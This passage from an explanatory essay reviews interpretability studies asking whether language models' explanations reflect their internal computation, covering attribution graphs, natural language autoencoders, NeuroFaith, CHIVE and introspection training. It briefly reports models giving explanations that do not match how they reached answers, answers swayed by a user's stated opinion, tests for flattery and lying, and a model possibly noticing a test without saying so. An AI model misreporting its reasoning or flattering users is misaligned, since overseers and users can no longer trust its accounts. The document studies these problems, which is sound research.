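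The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This description is partly right, since the model did combine the last digits, but it leaves out the estimate the model used to get the size of the sum.

An intervention supports this account of the last digits. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so the model could get the last digit of the date by adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

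Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add by developing whatever calculation gave the right answers in training, but learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote. This example is only one sum, but the suggestion applies even more naturally to literature. A model has learned from many essays that an interpretation of a poem should quote a line and draw a conclusion from it, and it can follow that pattern however it arrived at the interpretation.

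### Turning activations into sentences

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that outputs ordinary text. Its two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes one activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

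The researchers train both parts to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

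This objective does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Without preparation, the verbalizer produces nonsense, so the researchers first train it on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be attending to at the end of a passage.

#### From rabbit to mouse

The researchers tried the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 with the couplet about the carrot. At the line break, the tool's description already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this mattered, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

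When they added enough of it, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". Instead, it most often used "mouse" or "house", about equally often, although neither rhymes with "grab it". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result shows that editing the description can influence what the model writes. It is weaker evidence of a plan than the earlier interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and offer another experiment that avoids the problem. In it, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't mention any particular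 number. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers say it doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

#### Right themes, wrong details

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model is reading. One description of the couplet referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which was not in the prompt. Another, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and repeated claims.

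That advice limits what the tool can do for a close reading. It might show that a model had represented regret or self-deception while reading Frost. But to check the model's stated reason for a reading, we need to know which words led to it, and the descriptions tend to get that sort of detail wrong. Readers can check claims about the poem against its text, but they have no similar way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

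Researchers outside Anthropic later tested how much the tool depends on the summaries used to prepare it. They trained several autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. For one autoencoder, they added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared from the descriptions early in the main stage of training, which suggests that training removes material that doesn't help rebuild the activation.

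For another autoencoder, they had Claude fill the summaries with false statements. It rebuilt activations almost as well as a normally prepared one, with an FVE of 0.68 compared with 0.70, but a model judge found only 0.7% of its claims to be right about the text. Low reconstruction error is therefore no evidence that a description is true. One possible reason the autoencoder still rebuilt activations well is that nearly all the false summaries quoted the passage's last words correctly, which may be enough to rebuild much of the activation.

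The normally prepared autoencoder also did badly, with only 7.6% of its claims right. Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 does much better, getting 64% of its claims about themes right, 28% of those about named people and things, and 24% of those about details. The small experiment may therefore exaggerate the problem for large models, but even Anthropic's version gets most details wrong.

### Checking the concepts an explanation names

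Attribution graphs and autoencoders show what a model computes, but someone still has to compare those computations with the model's explanation. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) automates this comparison. It lists the concepts that an explanation names as important, looks for each one in the model's activations, and reports the share it finds. How informative this score is depends on how the method searches for the concepts.

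For two-step questions, the method checks only whether the concept is present. For example, when asked which country the director of the film *Persona* came from, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then answer Sweden. If the model's explanation names Bergman, the method checks whether another tool can decode "Bergman" from the activations at the film's title.

The test is stronger for sorting news articles and legal documents into categories. The researchers represent a concept such as "business" by the difference between the average activations for texts with and without it. They gradually subtract this difference as the model runs and measure how the probability of its answer changes. They count a concept only if removing it measurably changes this probability.

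The table gives the average percentage of named concepts that passed, for explanations of correct answers.

| Model | Two-step questions (present) | News articles (affects the answer) | Legal documents (affects the answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.4 | 54.6 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.8 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.8 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.1 | 86.6 | 94.8 |

The scores vary too much to support a general statement about how faithful models' explanations are. Mistral 7B did best on legal documents but second worst on two-step questions. The largest Gemma model did worse than the mid-sized one on both kinds of sorting.

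Even when the models answered two-step questions correctly, the correct middle step showed up in their activations only 48–65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes take a shortcut, linking the film straight to the country. A model could similarly link the title of Frost's poem straight to "self-deception". The decoding tool may also have missed some middle steps that the models did compute.

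The score doesn't penalize an explanation for leaving things out, because it covers only the concepts that the explanation names. A model that was strongly influenced by Frost's name could score 100% by citing only one line that had a small effect. Applying the stronger test to poems would also require texts that readers had labelled for concepts such as self-deception, and the readers might not agree on the labels.

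### Do these tools help to predict a model's behaviour?

In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues put tools that read activations to a harder test. Like Mayne and colleagues, they used prediction as the measure. They measured the effects of a large set of edits, then checked whether the tools made those effects easier to predict.

A system called CHIVE collects 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour, suggests causes and tests them by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses for each edit. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and after an edit renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

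In another case, which is close to interpretation, a user asked for a short script based on the tabloid headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Gemma wrote about the actor's secret donations to charity. When the edit changed "Crew" to "Fans", the charity story disappeared. Gemma had apparently read "gave the crew" as a literal gift.

The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim was true if the edit had moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had moved it by 15 or less. An agent then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some agents could also use one of three tools:

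- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations;
- a natural language autoencoder;
- a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into a small number of labelled features.

The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Each figure is the chance that an agent gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

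| What the agent had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when the agents could use the tools more often.

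#### Why the tools didn't help

The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues found that the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Its weaker hints mostly repeated what an agent could work out from the conversation.

For the tabloid headline, the description at the word "Crew" mentioned a television show from the 1960s but nothing about gifts or charity. The agent took this to mean the word didn't matter, and lowered its estimate of the chance that the edit would have an effect from 34% to 20%. A model's reading of Frost could pose the same difficulty, since a description that mentions two roads and a choice would be accurate but would only repeat what a reader already knows from the poem.

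Similar tools have done well at exposing secrets that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues explain that such a secret stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it, whereas a cause that is an ordinary feature of the prompt doesn't look out of place. By this reasoning, the tools might be better at revealing that a model is relying on remembered commentary, which isn't in the prompt, than at identifying which line of a poem it used. One of the study's coding cases lends this a little support. The autoencoder's output showed that Gemma was repeating a memorized association and ignoring the surrounding code, which led the agent to the right prediction.

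The researchers also questioned how much the tools discover. They described a model completing a couplet to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked how the model might do this. Opus 4.1 listed planning the rhyme in advance among its first three guesses in 8 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in all 10. Both models predate the paper on natural language autoencoders. But Lindsey and colleagues had described the same planning in March 2025, so at least the newer model may have learned about it in training.

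#### What the result leaves open

The agents could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The study is therefore not evidence against the interventions that revealed rhyme planning. It also didn't test attribution graphs, which trace connections between features and might supply the missing causal link.

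In a blog post about the paper, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were simple, and that more sophisticated ones may leave clearer traces. They still think the tools are valuable where no other evidence exists, such as when a model may have internally flagged a prompt as a possible test but its output doesn't mention this. But they recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only "suggestive evidence". With a poem, anyone can edit a line and ask the model again, which gives better evidence than these tools do.

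### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE's experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on types of prompt not in the training data.

One test used posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, with the user's own opinion added at the end. This resembles a user telling a chatbot that a poem is about courage before asking what it means. The model was asked whether it would have answered differently without the opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of those where it had not. Claude Opus 4.8, judging from the conversation alone, answered yes in 67% and 12% of these cases,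 respectively. The much larger Qwen model still answered yes too rarely, recognizing only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

The researchers also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words. The larger model became better at attributing its answers to a hint in the prompt. But on new cases, the explanations helped only weak models predict the effects of edits. They misled strong models with specific claims that were often wrong.

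A different model trained on the same data predicted the target model's behaviour just as well, so the improvement in predictions doesn't seem to come from introspection. The training may instead teach how models of this kind tend to behave.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate role from the chatbot, used only to answer questions about what the chatbot did. On tests for flattery, lying and similar behaviour, this role scored 0.907 on the same scale as the table above, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle and 0.776 for asking the chatbot directly. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The paper presents this as evidence that access to the chatbot's own computation helps.

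That comparison is less convincing than it looks. An outside model that only read the conversations, with none of this training, scored 0.828, so the two larger models may just have learned the task badly. The new role's high score is still encouraging, since it suggests that a model can learn to give much better answers about its own behaviour than chatbots give now. But detecting flattery is easier to check than explaining a reading of a poem, and the tests didn't include the latter.

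### From writing a couplet to interpreting a poem

The rhyme experiments track a model as it writes a couplet, not as it interprets a poem. A rhyme is convenient to study because it is one word in a known place, and software can check it with a pronouncing dictionary. A reading such as "the speaker is deceiving himself" is harder to study because it can take many forms, and the model may build it up over a whole poem.

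*Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) is closer to literature in its subject, but it also studies writing rather than interpretation. It identified 27,122 neurons whose activity distinguished literary prose from AI-generated text. Removing them should have made the model's prose less literary, but often improved it. A researcher who found neurons that respond to irony in Frost would likewise need to test the effect of removing them before concluding that they produce an ironic reading.

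The methods for such an experiment already exist. A researcher could use the new poem about two equally rusty keys and the version in which the woman's key is the rustier one. While the model reads the original, the researcher would replace its activations at the lines about the rust with those from the edited version. If the model then answered less often that the woman will mislead her grandchildren, that would show it had used what it computed at those lines. Replacing the activations at an unrelated line would serve as a control.

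Editing Frost's poem leaves open whether the model bases its self-deception reading on its memory of the original lines or on something else, such as the title. To investigate, the researcher could reverse both lines in the prompt, then look for features that still represent the roads as equally worn and suppress them. If the reading then became rare, the model had been relying on its memory of the lines, and its stated reason was true even though the prompt no longer supported it. If the reading persisted, the title would be a more likely source, though the researcher might have missed some relevant features.

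Both experiments require access to the model's internal computations, which commercial chatbots don't give their users.
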